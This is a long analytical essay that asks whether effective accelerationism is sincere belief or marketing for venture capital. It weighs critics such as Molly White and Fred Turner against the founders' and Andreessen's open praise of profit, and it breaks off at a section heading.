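# Effective accelerationism as marketing and as an ideology for capital

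## What effective accelerationism is and what the charge against it means

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), to go as fast as markets can drive it, with few legal limits. They expect faster progress to relieve poverty, war and climate change, and eventually to carry intelligence beyond the Earth. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders appeal to physics and evolution. They argue that the universe favours forms of matter that capture and use more energy, that life and capitalism are both products of this tendency, and that people ought to help it along. They use the term "techno-capital" for technology and markets, seen as one self-reinforcing process of growth. They think regulation narrows the range of things people try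 and so slows how quickly a civilisation adapts.

The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members fear disaster from AI. E/acc adherents call such people "doomers", and anyone who wants to slow AI down a "decel". Not all adherents reject safety work. In a post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the pseudonymous co-founder bayeslord wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work". He objected to fear as the main guide to policy, and to the power that fearful people might hand to governments.

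Critics have called effective accelerationism a sales pitch. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, wrote of "a thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's old impulses. That accusation combines several claims, which are easier to separate if we know who adopted the label, when, and how they make their living.

### From a joke label to a manifesto

In May 2022 four people using the names Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle published a newsletter, the movement's earliest known text. Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter the same month, and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", or deliberately unserious. He and bayeslord described how the movement began in an online discussion in early 2023, recorded in a rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had been talking in Twitter's live audio rooms at three or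 four in the morning, to perhaps five or twenty listeners. They decided to "troll" the effective altruists, and put what bayeslord called a joke label on beliefs that many people already held.

The physics notes followed in July 2022. The movement's early manifesto, quoted by Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*, had a more fatalistic tone: the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), took part in the 2023 discussion. He became the best-known investor to endorse e/acc, but in that discussion he said he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He then argued for speeding up technology without appealing to thermodynamics. He said the main trouble since the 1970s has been stagnation, and that too little growth turns politics into a fight over who gets what. "Nailed it," Jezos replied.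 From early on, then, the label covered at least two arguments for the same policy, and a mistake in the founders' physics would not affect Andreessen's economic argument.

In 2023, investors began to put "e/acc" in their online profiles. The Irish Times (2023) reported in September that Andreessen had done so, along with Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The New Atlantis also named the co-founders of two software companies, Notion and Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. A tag in a profile is weak evidence of conviction because it is easy to add or remove. By January 2024, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) reported that Andreessen had used it "at one time". Elon Musk, whom many adherents admire, kept his distance and told them to be careful.

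On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,000 words, on a16z's website. He praised free markets and the "techno-capital machine", and included Beff Jezos in a closing list of "patron saints". Fortune (2023) noted that he mentioned regulation by name only once, when he listed "regulatory capture", in which companies bend a regulator to their own ends, among the enemies of progress. He expressed his hostility to rules in other terms. He also listed "statism" and "central planning" as enemies and, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reported, wrote that impeding AI "is a form of murder". The firm was still promoting the essay on 1 January 2026, when it re-released the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it.

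In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon had also founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up (Mollman, 2023, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*). He soon began giving interviews under his own name.

### How a venture fund earns money

Under his pseudonym, Verdon had called charity a waste. "Simply invest in inspiring startups instead," he wrote, in a post that Ali Breland quoted in Mother Jones. Venture capital firms invest in start-ups as their business, mostly with other people's money. A firm raises a fund from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families, buys shares in young companies, and waits, often for about ten years, until it can sell them on the stock market or to a larger company. The managers earn a yearly fee based on the size of the fund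 and a share of any profit.

Take a fund of $1 billion with a 2% fee and a 20% share of profit. The fee brings the managers $20 million a year whatever happens, or $200 million over ten years if the terms stay the same. If the fund returns $3 billion, the profit is $2 billion, and the managers keep a fifth of it: $400 million on top of the fees. The outside investors receive the other $2.6 billion. If the fund returns only the $1 billion it started with, there is no profit to share and the managers have just their fees. (Real contracts are fussier. Fees often fall in later years, for example, and many funds must pay back the fees before the managers take a share of profit.)

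Most start-ups fail or return little, so a fund's profit usually comes from a few of its companies, and a regulation that hurts one of them can sharply reduce it. Suppose that half of the $3 billion comes from a tenth share in one AI company worth $15 billion, and that a new licensing rule halves what buyers will pay for that company. The fund now returns $2.25 billion. Its profit drops to $1.25 billion and the managers' share to $250 million. The rule has cost the managers $150 million, more than a third of what they would have earned from the profit.

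Some rules can benefit a fund, however. A costly safety requirement can help a large, established company if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The New Atlantis mentions onlookers who suspect the big AI laboratories of favouring regulation for this reason. An investor's interest therefore depends on what the fund owns. An investor with many small, young companies has more to fear from the fixed costs of compliance than one with a large stake in a market leader.

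Managers usually raise their next fund while most of the current one is still in unsold shares, and they point to the estimated value of those shares as proof of skill. If the estimates persuade investors to put $2 billion into the next fund, the yearly fee doubles to $40 million. These estimates depend heavily on what other investors expect, so a widespread belief that AI will grow fast and unhindered is worth money to a fund even before its companies make a profit.

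The value of a good reputation among founders is harder to estimate. The most promising founders can choose between investors, and one firm's money is as good as another's, so firms compete on advice, contacts, and a reputation for siding with people who build companies. Missing one exceptional company can cost a firm more than several bad investments. Publishing an essay in praise of builders is an inexpensive way to earn their goodwill. But an investor who simply admired builders would write the same essay, so we can't tell from a fund's finances whether an investor wrote it out of admiration or to win over founders.

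### Origin, function, truth and intention

The word "ideology" adds to the confusion because it can be neutral or critical. The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes its uses in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which is reprinted in *Ideology* (Eagleton, 1994). In a descriptive sense, every group has an ideology because every group has beliefs. In what Geuss calls the programmatic sense, an ideology is a plan of action based on an explicit theory of how society works. He adds that a doctrine of leaving markets alone can qualify, even though its plan is largely not to interfere. E/acc is clearly an ideology in both of these neutral senses.

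The charge uses the critical sense. A critic who calls a set of beliefs ideological means that something is wrong with it, and Geuss distinguished three kinds of fault. The beliefs may have a tainted origin, such as the believer's own interest. They may have a bad function, such as propping up an unjust arrangement. Or they may be false, confused or badly supported. Philosophers still use this division, and *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) opens its survey of critical theories with it.

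The marketing charge differs from all of these because it is about intention. It is the claim that someone promotes e/acc in order to sell a firm, a fund, a reputation or a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) distinguishes partiality, a bias that usually grows out of a person's situation without any intention, from partisanship, which can be a conscious construction. Marketing is always conscious, but an ideology in the critical sense need not be, and many of the theorists who use the term assume that the people under its influence are unaware of it.

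Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a man with a cellar full of umbrellas to sell believes it will rain this afternoon only because he hopes it will, and he tells nobody. His belief has an interested origin, but it sells no umbrellas, and it may still rain. Now suppose he has no opinion, and the weather office issues a careful forecast of rain that raises his sales. The forecast serves him, although it is sound and nobody at the office had him in mind. A stranger who misreads a barometer on a dry day and expects rain has a false belief with no interest behind it and no effect on trade. Finally, if the seller copies the office's forecast onto a board outside his shop to draw customers and nobody reads it, he is marketing a well-supported claim that he did not invent and that has not helped him.

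A convenient origin does not make a belief false. The size of the hopeful seller's stock, for example, has no effect on the weather. To conclude that a belief is false because of how it arose is to commit the genetic fallacy. Geuss distinguishes how someone came to a belief from what justifies it, and gives the example of a person who keeps up a virtuous habit out of vanity, where the habit may still be right although the motive is poor.

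Geuss allows that an unsavoury history is a reason to examine a belief with more than the usual care. How much more depends on whether the speaker gives an argument or asks to be taken at their word. Readers can check the figures in Andreessen's argument about growth since the 1970s, whatever his financial interests. But if he asks them to take his word for what AI companies need, his stake in such companies is a good reason to discount it. Likewise, if a large laboratory calls for regulation because it hopes to burden its rivals, that is a reason to be wary of its testimony, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

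### What evidence would bear on each claim

Judging a claim about the origin of someone's beliefs requires knowing what they believed before acquiring a stake, whether their views changed when their investments did, and whether people with nothing to gain share those views. Verdon says he had slid into nihilism as a young physicist and that thinking about the forces behind life pulled him out. Money plays no part in that account, but he has a stake in how the question is answered. Business Insider observed that many of e/acc's proponents are investors, founders and engineers who would gain financially from faster technology. This leaves open whether the prospect of gain produced the belief or whether people who already believed in technology went to work in it.

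Geuss also describes a stricter version of the charge from origin, which might escape the genetic fallacy. In this version, people hold their beliefs from motives they could not admit to themselves without seeing that they had no reason to keep believing. This is harder to bring against e/acc than against most ideologies. Verdon said on a podcast that he was "for billionaires" and, as Mollman reported, praised some of them as "good capital allocators". Someone who says this in public is not hiding a fondness for wealth from himself, though he could still be unaware of how much his own prospects affect his judgement.

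A record of who gained from e/acc is evidence for a claim about its function, but on its own it shows only an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that to give a belief a function is to say that it exists, or has the features it has, because of what it does for someone, and that such a claim needs a mechanism. Investors might have spread e/acc's message, or hired and funded the people who wrote it, because it helped them, while messages that did not help them faded away. It would also be useful to know whether policy would have been the same without e/acc.

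Geuss also distinguishes supporting an arrangement from justifying it. A belief that resistance is futile can keep rulers in place without making them look legitimate. E/acc writing contains both kinds of argument. The claim that techno-capital "cannot be stopped" discourages opponents, while Andreessen tries to justify the arrangement by claiming that free markets lift people out of poverty. In either case, the critic needs the further premise that the arrangement is bad. Geuss considers several definitions of domination and finds that even an unequal distribution of power is not enough by itself to condemn the beliefs that uphold it. If light regulation of AI is best for nearly everyone, a belief that supports it does good and also makes money for investors.

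Whether the beliefs are true or well supported is a question for physics, economics and the study of AI risk, and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But Geuss lists some typical mistakes that mark a belief as ideological, and e/acc has a plausible candidate for each. One is to present a value judgement as a fact, as the founders may do when they speak of following the "will of the universe". Another is to take something people do, such as trading in markets, for a natural process outside their control. A third is to mistake a group's own interest for everyone's. A fourth is to treat a self-fulfilling belief as an independent prediction; if enough people decide that nobody can stop AI, nobody will stop it. Establishing that e/acc makes any of these mistakes would require going through the argument in question.

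The marketing charge needs evidence of purpose, such as plans, budgets, publication timed to a fundraising round or a vote on a bill, or different messages for founders and legislators. Conduct is also evidence, especially when acting on the professed belief would cost the believer money. Sincerity does not settle the matter, because people often sell things they believe in, and neither does a wish to persuade. Verdon said in the 2023 discussion that he had designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning an idea built to spread and to beat rival ideas, and that he wanted "a viral ideology". He therefore intended to promote it, but the purpose he gave was to cheer up talented friends whom fear of AI had made miserable, and to get them building. Bayeslord said in the same conversation that how fast the label spread had surprised them, and that they had kept their principles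 short and vague because they were too busy to write long rebuttals. Those remarks date from before Forbes linked Verdon's name to the account, and they concern only the founders. Andreessen, by contrast, published his manifesto under his own name, on the website of a firm invested in dozens of AI companies.

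## The case that it is branding for commercial interests

Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, published her essay in Citation Needed in November 2023, just after a boardroom fight at OpenAI had brought e/acc to attention outside Silicon Valley. She argued that the tech industry keeps producing philosophies that look deeply considered and all happen to suit their adherents' wealth. She asked where to find the former billionaires who had adopted one of these philosophies and then decided they could not defend their fortunes, and which of the industry's thinkers had written 5,000 words in praise of community aid.

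White also offered an explanation for the timing. Technology workers were organising, bets on cryptocurrency had damaged a16z's reputation, and legislators who regretted their earlier leniency were turning their attention to cryptocurrency and AI. She concluded that Andreessen, despite the futuristic language of his manifesto, "wants to go back" to the years when the public revered founders and little stood between him and enormous profits. Ali Breland, in Mother Jones (2024), cited polling that fits this account, which found that between 2018 and 2021 Americans lost more confidence in Amazon, Facebook and Google than in any other major institution. He described e/acc as "denial and bargaining" by an industry grieving for its reputation. But the dates fit another explanation equally well, because powerful language models reached the public at about the same time and people excited by them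 would also have wanted a slogan.

Breland's main charge is that e/acc's boosters care less about a coherent theory, or about what happens to humanity, than about "creating a moral justification for getting ridiculously rich". His evidence is that adherents have not settled what role people would have in the future they want, and have set no measure of whether the world was getting better. But plenty of sincere movements have had muddled theories, and e/acc's founders had an innocent excuse for theirs, since they were writing in a hurry and partly as a joke.

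Fred Turner, who studies the history of Silicon Valley at Stanford, told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *from counterculture to cyberculture*, that accelerationism is "a profitable discourse" for people who make and sell technology. He also said that the heads of large technology firms run them almost as dictators, and because the firms run smoothly, they come to think society would do well if it were run the same way. They see politics, which has to divide resources between competing groups, as waste. If the public agrees that engineers can solve social problems better than governments, decisions pass from voters to the people who own the systems.

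There are at least four different mechanisms in these accusations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### A moral licence for profit

E/acc can give people a moral licence, a belief that lets them do with a clear conscience what they already wanted to do. The argument is that new companies advance human welfare and profit shows which of them do it best, so anyone who pursues profit is already doing good and need not give money away as well. Breland quotes Andreessen stating the conclusion: "technological innovation in a market system is inherently philanthropic".

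Turner heard the same reasoning at Google in 2006 and 2007. Employees told him that the company avoided evil, so he asked them what was good. They said that providing information was good, and that Google provided it. He asked whether they meant that what was good for Google was good for the world, and they said of course, and meant it. As profits grew, Turner said, executives took the money as a sign that they were right and began to see regulators as an obstacle to a system that worked well.

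The argument is weakest where it relies on profit. Profit depends on what customers will pay, and it leaves out costs that fall on other people, which economists call externalities. White gives climate change and online radicalisation as examples. Turner added that people often use a product because everyone around them uses it, so sales are a poor substitute for a vote. Sun raised the optimists' reply that growth can make everyone richer and so avoid a fight over how wealth is divided. Turner said he supported abundance, but that even when there is more wealth, some people still take more than others and use it to build power.

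Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the idea of a licence to risk-taking. Venture capitalists bet on technologies that do not yet exist and companies that do not yet make money. Some claim to be safeguarding humanity's future, which presents an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. This is a useful addition because managers need a reason to keep making investments that mostly fail. But investors took such risks long before anyone justified them as protecting humanity's future.

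### A badge for employers and investors

Breland also reported a more mundane use for e/acc. Someone who adds the label to a display name tells possible employers and investors that he is "vaguely transgressive" and shares their outlook. Maxwell Foley, a writer he interviewed, said that many technology workers treat philosophical ideas "almost as toys" and use e/acc to network. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), which comes from a different political direction, similarly describes e/acc as a fashionable personal brand by that autumn. People associated acceleration with optimism, with a16z's portfolio companies and with being "based", internet slang for not caring what respectable people think.

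An employer can learn something from a signal only if people who lack the quality it is meant to show would find it hard or risky to send. Anyone can type the e/acc label, and using it was risky only because it might annoy a future boss who sympathised with effective altruism. That risk fell when the head of Y Combinator adopted the label and co-hosted a panel at which Beff Jezos appeared on screen as a bare-chested muscleman, so the label became less informative. A fashion of this kind should fade once everyone important has joined, whether or not its ideas are true.

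The label's use as a badge explains its spread among people with careers to advance better than it explains its origin. The movement's founders used false names and had almost no audience, so they were unlikely to be using it to find jobs. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a mixed following that included well-known venture capitalists, far-right performers who enjoyed the attention and the payments Twitter made to popular accounts, and founders of "bootstrapped" companies, which grow on their own revenue without outside investors. Those company founders had customers and perhaps recruits to impress, but no venture capitalists. The New Atlantis reported that some of the better-known adopters used the label as a sign of solidarity, and readers can't tell from a profile alone whether its owner wants friends or funding.

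### Distraction from present harms

White's third complaint is that talk of superhuman machines draws attention away from what AI companies are doing now. If the public expects AI either to destroy everyone or to cure every disease, it has little patience for biased algorithms, the erosion of artists' rights or "ghost labor", the badly paid and mostly invisible human work behind AI products. She wrote that this was "no coincidence" and very convenient for those who stand to profit. Breland made the related argument that societies already know how to reduce maternal deaths and homelessness, and that if voters and donors will not pay for these measures now, they won't change their minds because a machine recommends them.

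Belsunces Gonçalves argues that distant promises can sustain attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which lasts until customers try the product. What he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can show in the present that the promise has failed. *Muskian Futurism* (Ranger and Ranger, 2025), a study of Elon Musk's public persona, extends the point to warnings. Musk, who owns an AI company, has said that there is a 20% chance of AI destroying civilisation. Ranger and Ranger argue that this threat advertises the product, because a technology that could end civilisation must be powerful and whoever controls it must matter.

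If optimism and fear about AI are both marketing, it is hard to say what an AI company could tell the public that would count against the charge. *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (Toscano, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus devotes 92 of its 300 pages to risks and warns that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Although this can be read as a boast, American securities law requires a company to tell investors about the main risks it faces, and a company that left out a danger it believed in would be misleading them.

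White does not measure whether attention to superintelligence has reduced attention to bias or labour, and by her own account, legislators in 2023 were considering several worries about the industry at once. Her argument also assumes that very capable AI is far off. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, are hostile to the industry and scorn the idea that its chatbots are close to thinking as people do, but they find it "highly credible" that an AI will perform at postdoctoral level in every academic discipline between 2027 and 2032. If they are right, public debate about such systems is not a distraction.

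Their own version of the complaint avoids this difficulty. They discuss accelerationism without naming e/acc, and suggest that belief in superintelligence makes the coming change less painful. Executives can admit that AI will cheapen intellectual work and force many people out of their occupations, because they believe later abundance requires it. In this version, believers see the present harms and have a reason to accept them.

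### Regulation as murder, or as futile

The last mechanism bears most directly on policy. The manifesto bases its charge of murder on a claim that 404 Media also quoted: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen meant deaths that an AI could have prevented if no one had stopped it from being built. He also wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, although he had accused those people of murder. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) quotes another line in which he called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation".

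The argument has a sound core. AI could save lives, for instance by improving medicine, and if a rule delays such a system, some people who would have lived will die. Patients' groups make the same complaint about slow drug approval.

The word "any" makes Andreessen's sentence too broad, because he counts the deaths that caution causes and leaves out those it prevents. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing disease would save 1,000 lives a month, and a regulator insists on six months of tests. If the system works, the delay leads to 6,000 deaths. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the system has a hidden fault, which the tests would find and which would otherwise kill 100,000 people before anyone noticed. Immediate release would then cause 10,000 deaths on average, more than the delay. If the fault would kill only 10,000 people, that average drops to 1,000, and the tests cause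 more deaths than they prevent. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a delay saves lives overall depends on the size and likelihood of the fault.

The word "murder" is a second problem. It normally means killing on purpose, and a regulator who delays a product to prevent deaths does not intend to kill. A looser definition would include people Andreessen did not mean to accuse, such as an investor who could have financed a malaria drug but chose a photo-sharing app, and so also left the world without something that would have saved lives. One can reply that failing to help is different from standing in the way, and many moral philosophers would agree. But then the accusation applies to legislators who block a product and never to investors who decline to fund one, which critics can fairly cite as a sign that the argument protects investors.

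In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, attacked the claim that regulation is futile. If technology follows a fixed path, he argued, there is nothing to deliberate about, and people who ask questions are merely in the way. He thinks stories of inevitability "conveniently serve those already in power", since they persuade everyone else to stop trying. His objection doesn't depend on why people tell these stories.

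The two claims contradict each other at full strength, because nobody can be guilty of preventing AI if nobody can stop it. An accelerationist can reconcile them by saying that AI is certain in the long run but that governments can delay it, and that people die during the delay. This gives up most of the fatalism, since governments then have real influence over when AI arrives, and possibly over what kind arrives, which is what Brock wanted to establish. A critic might suspect that anyone who uses both arguments at full strength chose the conclusion first, because one is aimed at people who think regulation would work and the other at people who think it would be right.

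As 404 Media observed, Andreessen wants "markets" to determine how AI is used, a choice that would otherwise also involve governments and the people the technology affects, and in a market the people with capital to invest have more say than most.

### Cover or conviction

Critics agree that e/acc is useful to rich people but disagree about whether those people believe it. White thinks such philosophies do more to help the wealthy justify their choices afterwards than to influence important decisions. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post on a blog about the older accelerationist tradition, more bluntly dismisses e/acc as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". The complaint in Palladium is that adherents do not take their own subject seriously. On this view, anyone who really expected AI to surpass people and wanted nobody to control the process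 would have to admit that they favour replacing humanity with machines, but most adherents use advanced AI as a political totem and have not thought that far.

Ranger and Ranger call contemporary futurism "an extension of marketing" because, they argue, people rarely publicise such predictions without a financial reason to create excitement. They also describe how a doctrine might serve the rich without anyone designing it to. Their example is Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace elected governments with city-states run by chief executives. They think his work became influential because it suited the billionaires who endorsed it, but they leave open whether he persuaded those patrons or their money made him prominent. This is a conjecture about Yarvin, and supporting the same claim about e/acc would require examples of rival ideas that failed because nobody rich had a use for them.

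Other critics think it is more dangerous to assume that the beliefs are insincere. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, grants that the promise of superintelligence in SpaceX's June 2026 share sale was typical speculative hype, but says the hype rests on sincere beliefs, including a hope of merging human minds with machines. Until 2025 she had dismissed these beliefs as too strange to be worth debating. She changed her mind because the people who held them had gained power and were using it to dismantle public institutions. She is criticizing a whole family of beliefs about technology, not e/acc in particular.

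*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also criticizes e/acc chiefly for a belief, its "blind faith in markets" as a guide for technology. Metcalf instead treats accelerationism as a strategy. He argues that people whose aims are too unpopular to win elections hope to use their control of AI to restructure society before anyone can object. His evidence is strongest on the second Trump administration's hurried use of AI in government and weaker on what the accelerationists want. He says they assume that AI overlords will rule humanity, but in the manifesto passage he quotes at the start of his article, Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us".

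Whether e/acc is a cover or a sincere belief affects how its critics can respond. If it is a cover, its adherents should drop it when it stops being profitable, and critics can do it serious damage by showing who profits. If they believe it, they may persist at a loss, and publicity about their investments will not dissuade them. Opponents would then have to show that the beliefs are wrong, or limit what the believers can do. Boucher and McAvan take a position in between. They think technology leaders are convinced superintelligence is coming and also use science fiction as a stock of "readymades", ideas they can pick up when they need to justify a plan or describe a future.

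Toscano agrees that the industry's ideology is "also always a sales pitch", and says that words help Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, sustain a market value much larger than its revenue. But he doubts that the technology right's ideas deserve so much attention, because many of the legal and technical instruments it uses were in place under earlier governments. He also reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, began to present himself as centre-left after the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026. Karp says he has been a Democrat all his life, and he is not an e/acc figure, but a message that changes with the customer is much better evidence of marketing than one that merely suits the seller.

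### From benefit to motive

Much of the critique relies on the weaker kind of evidence. 404 Media openly argued from who Andreessen is and where he published, telling readers they "should all infer" that investors like him stand to gain most if markets alone decide the future of AI. Such investors do stand to gain, but a sincere believer in technology and an opportunist could hold the same shares and publish the same essay.

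Andreessen's earlier essays don't help much either in deciding whether he was sincere or promoting his investments. White and 404 Media both mention "Why Software Is Eating the World", from 2011, and "It's Time to Build", from 2020, and 404 Media says that he wrote them to support his investments. Sincere belief would also explain a consistent record over twelve years. But he co-founded a16z in 2009, before either essay, so defenders cannot use them to show that he held these beliefs before he had a financial stake.

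White's comparison with effective altruism creates a different problem. She makes nearly the same charges against both movements: each can justify almost anything its adherents want, and each diverts attention from present harms. Yet many effective altruists want AI development to slow down, while e/acc supporters want it to speed up. A shared motive cannot explain why their supporters favor opposite policies. At most it explains why wealthy people in the same industry like having a philosophy at all. White would probably accept this, since she was attacking Silicon Valley's habits in general and warned readers against treating the two movements as the only sides in the debate.

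She also concedes that some effective altruists give away a substantial part of their earnings and live modestly. This weakens her claim that these philosophies always suit their adherents' wealth, but the charge against e/acc is stronger because of a difference between the two movements. Effective altruists ask rich people to give money away, while e/acc's proponents ask investors to keep investing. When Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate who was effective altruism's best-known donor, seemed to give little of his fortune to the causes he had championed, critics could call him a hypocrite by the movement's own standard. An investor can follow e/acc completely without giving up anything, so his doing so is almost no evidence of whether he believes it.

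## The case that its believers mean what they say

Defenders of e/acc can accept most of the facts its critics cite. Its best-known backers are rich, own shares in technology companies, and would probably get richer if technology advanced faster. Defenders deny that the philosophy conceals any of this. E/acc's founders openly state their admiration for capitalism, though Molly White, writing in Citation Needed of a "veneer", implied that something less presentable lay underneath.

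### Praise of profit in plain sight

In July 2022, when few people had heard of the movement, the founders wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They described companies as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and argued that competition sends those resources to the companies most useful to civilisation.

Verdon called charity a waste for a related reason. A charity, he wrote in the post reported by Mother Jones, is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". He also praised Google co-founder Larry Page for saying he would rather give money to Elon Musk or similar founders than to philanthropic causes. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon argued that a non-profit stops working when its money runs out, while a company that sells something useful can pay for its own growth. On climate change,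 for example, he preferred Musk's profitable companies to attempts to manage the problem by shrinking the economy.

This is a real argument about which organisations last, although it leaves out people who can't pay. A company can't support itself by supplying mosquito nets to families with no money, however much the nets are worth to them.

In the same interview, Verdon compared billionaires' power to "proof of stake voting". In some cryptocurrencies, people who hold more of the currency have more say in confirming transactions. Verdon thinks wealth works similarly, because someone who invests well earns more money to invest. He said politicians win elections by speaking well on television and have no such record. Mollman also reported his argument that a company usually plans a few years ahead at most, while a billionaire who wants to leave a legacy can plan for decades or centuries. The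 comparison fits someone who has made many good investments better than it fits an heir or someone who made one lucky bet.

Andreessen (2023) was just as frank in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest rather than his kindness. He also borrowed the economist David Friedman's claim that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force. Andreessen wrote that love does not work on a large scale and force has failed, so "Let's stick with money." A routine legal notice below the essay identifies a16z as a registered investment adviser and links to a list of its investments, where readers can start checking what Andreessen owns.

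The founders also published views that would make poor advertising. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not live in human bodies, and Verdon called himself a post-humanist. The complaint in Palladium that adherents avoid admitting they might favour replacing people with machines does not apply to him. Andreessen, writing for a larger audience, wrote that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He may disagree with Verdon, but he left out the claim that would be hardest to sell.

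The believers' openness about wanting to make money is a much better defence against the accusation of hypocrisy than against the charge of marketing, because selling rarely depends on hiding that wish. Everyone who sees a car advertisement knows that the manufacturer wants to sell cars. Founders choosing between investors may be drawn partly by hearing that profit is honourable.

Verdon was also less open about his methods and his own business than about capitalism in general. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the early jokes and memes were "camouflage", because people who care about status find it hard to argue with a cartoon. He and his friends made what he called packets of information with "high memetic fitness", designed to suit the algorithms that decide what people see online. The jokes hid how serious he was, but his liking for profit was visible throughout.

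He also said that he wrote the manifesto around the time he founded Extropic. Until December 2023, people who read Beff Jezos's posts in favour of fast AI could not know that the writer owned part of an AI hardware company. He said he kept his identity secret because he had picked up the habit at X, Google's research laboratory, and because he wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his job or record. The second reason is more convincing for his physics than for his advice on AI policy, where readers would want to know about his stake. But the secrecy makes one version of the marketing charge less likely, since an anonymous account can't do much to advertise a company that nobody connects with it.

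### The 2% that innovators keep

Andreessen's defence of profit goes beyond admitting that he likes it. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, whom he also lists among his patron saints, he wrote that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it produces. The other 98% goes to society, mostly to people who use the technology. Innovation in a market is therefore "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". (The exact ratio of 98 to 2 is 49 to 1.)

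The figure comes from Nordhaus's 2004 working paper on what he called Schumpeterian profits, meaning profits beyond the normal return for investing money and taking risks. As NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains, Nordhaus wanted to know whether new technology mainly lowers prices for customers or raises profits for producers. He studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators captured 7% of an innovation's benefit in the first year. He estimated that this profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea and better products appeared. Together, these estimates imply that innovators received 2.2% of the total benefit.

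Suppose a new manufacturing process saves the economy $100 million every year from now on. Its inventor keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $0.9 million in the tenth, and everyone else gets the rest. After ten years the inventor has collected about $31 million out of $1 billion, or 3%. After twenty years the share is below 2%, because the savings continue after the inventor's profit has almost disappeared. Economists usually give less weight to benefits that are further in the future. With a discount rate of 9% a year, the inventor's share over the whole life of the process is 2.2%, the same as Nordhaus's estimate.

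This calculation leaves out most of what investors earn, because Andreessen's ratio compares society's gain only with the innovator's exceptional profit. Founders and investors also receive an ordinary return on capital. NBER reports that American companies outside finance made an average after-tax profit of 5.9% a year on their capital over four decades. Schumpeterian profits, the exceptional profits from innovation, came to 0.19% of the cost of replacing the capital, and the remainder was roughly the normal return that investors require.

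The 2.2% is also an average over very different industries. Nobody can own the general knowledge behind weather forecasting, so improvements there reach the public as lower prices. Drug companies have strong patents and well-defined products, so they may keep a large fraction of the benefit. We therefore can't use the average to predict how much an AI company will keep.

Nordhaus tested his estimate of how much innovators usually keep of the benefits they create on the technology boom of the late 1990s. He took computers, software, telecommunications and similar industries to be 5% of the economy, and supposed that their yearly productivity growth had jumped from 5% to 15%. That would add about $75 billion in benefits a year at first. If the companies could keep 90% of those benefits, the value of their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to what happened between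 1995 and 2000. Under his own estimate, the rise should have been only $400 billion. He suspected that investors had greatly overestimated how much these companies could keep, and saw some evidence that they kept even less than older industries, because rivals could enter easily and information is cheap to copy.

AI has some of the same features. If competitors can soon match a new model, its maker will have to cut prices and users will get most of the value. But training a leading model is expensive, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so those who control these resources may keep much more than 2%. If an AI company kept 30% of the value it created, everyone else would still get more than twice as much as the company, but far less than 50 times as much. Investors who pay very high prices for AI companies are betting that the companies will keep a large share or that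 the total will be enormous.

Even if the ratio holds for AI, it does not show that AI should have few rules. American governments regulated medicines, aircraft and cars during much of the period Nordhaus studied, so his figure comes from markets that often had a good deal of regulation. The ratio also does not show that investing is better than giving, because one more investor adds little to a start-up that other people would have funded anyway, however useful its product turns out to be.

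The word "philanthropic" also fits poorly, because it usually describes people who give something up for others. Andreessen could reply, following Smith, that a butcher's customers eat just as well whatever the butcher's motives. That is a fair defense of profit-seeking if only results matter, but because it sets motives aside, it can't also be evidence of why investors promote e/acc.

### A response to years of hostility

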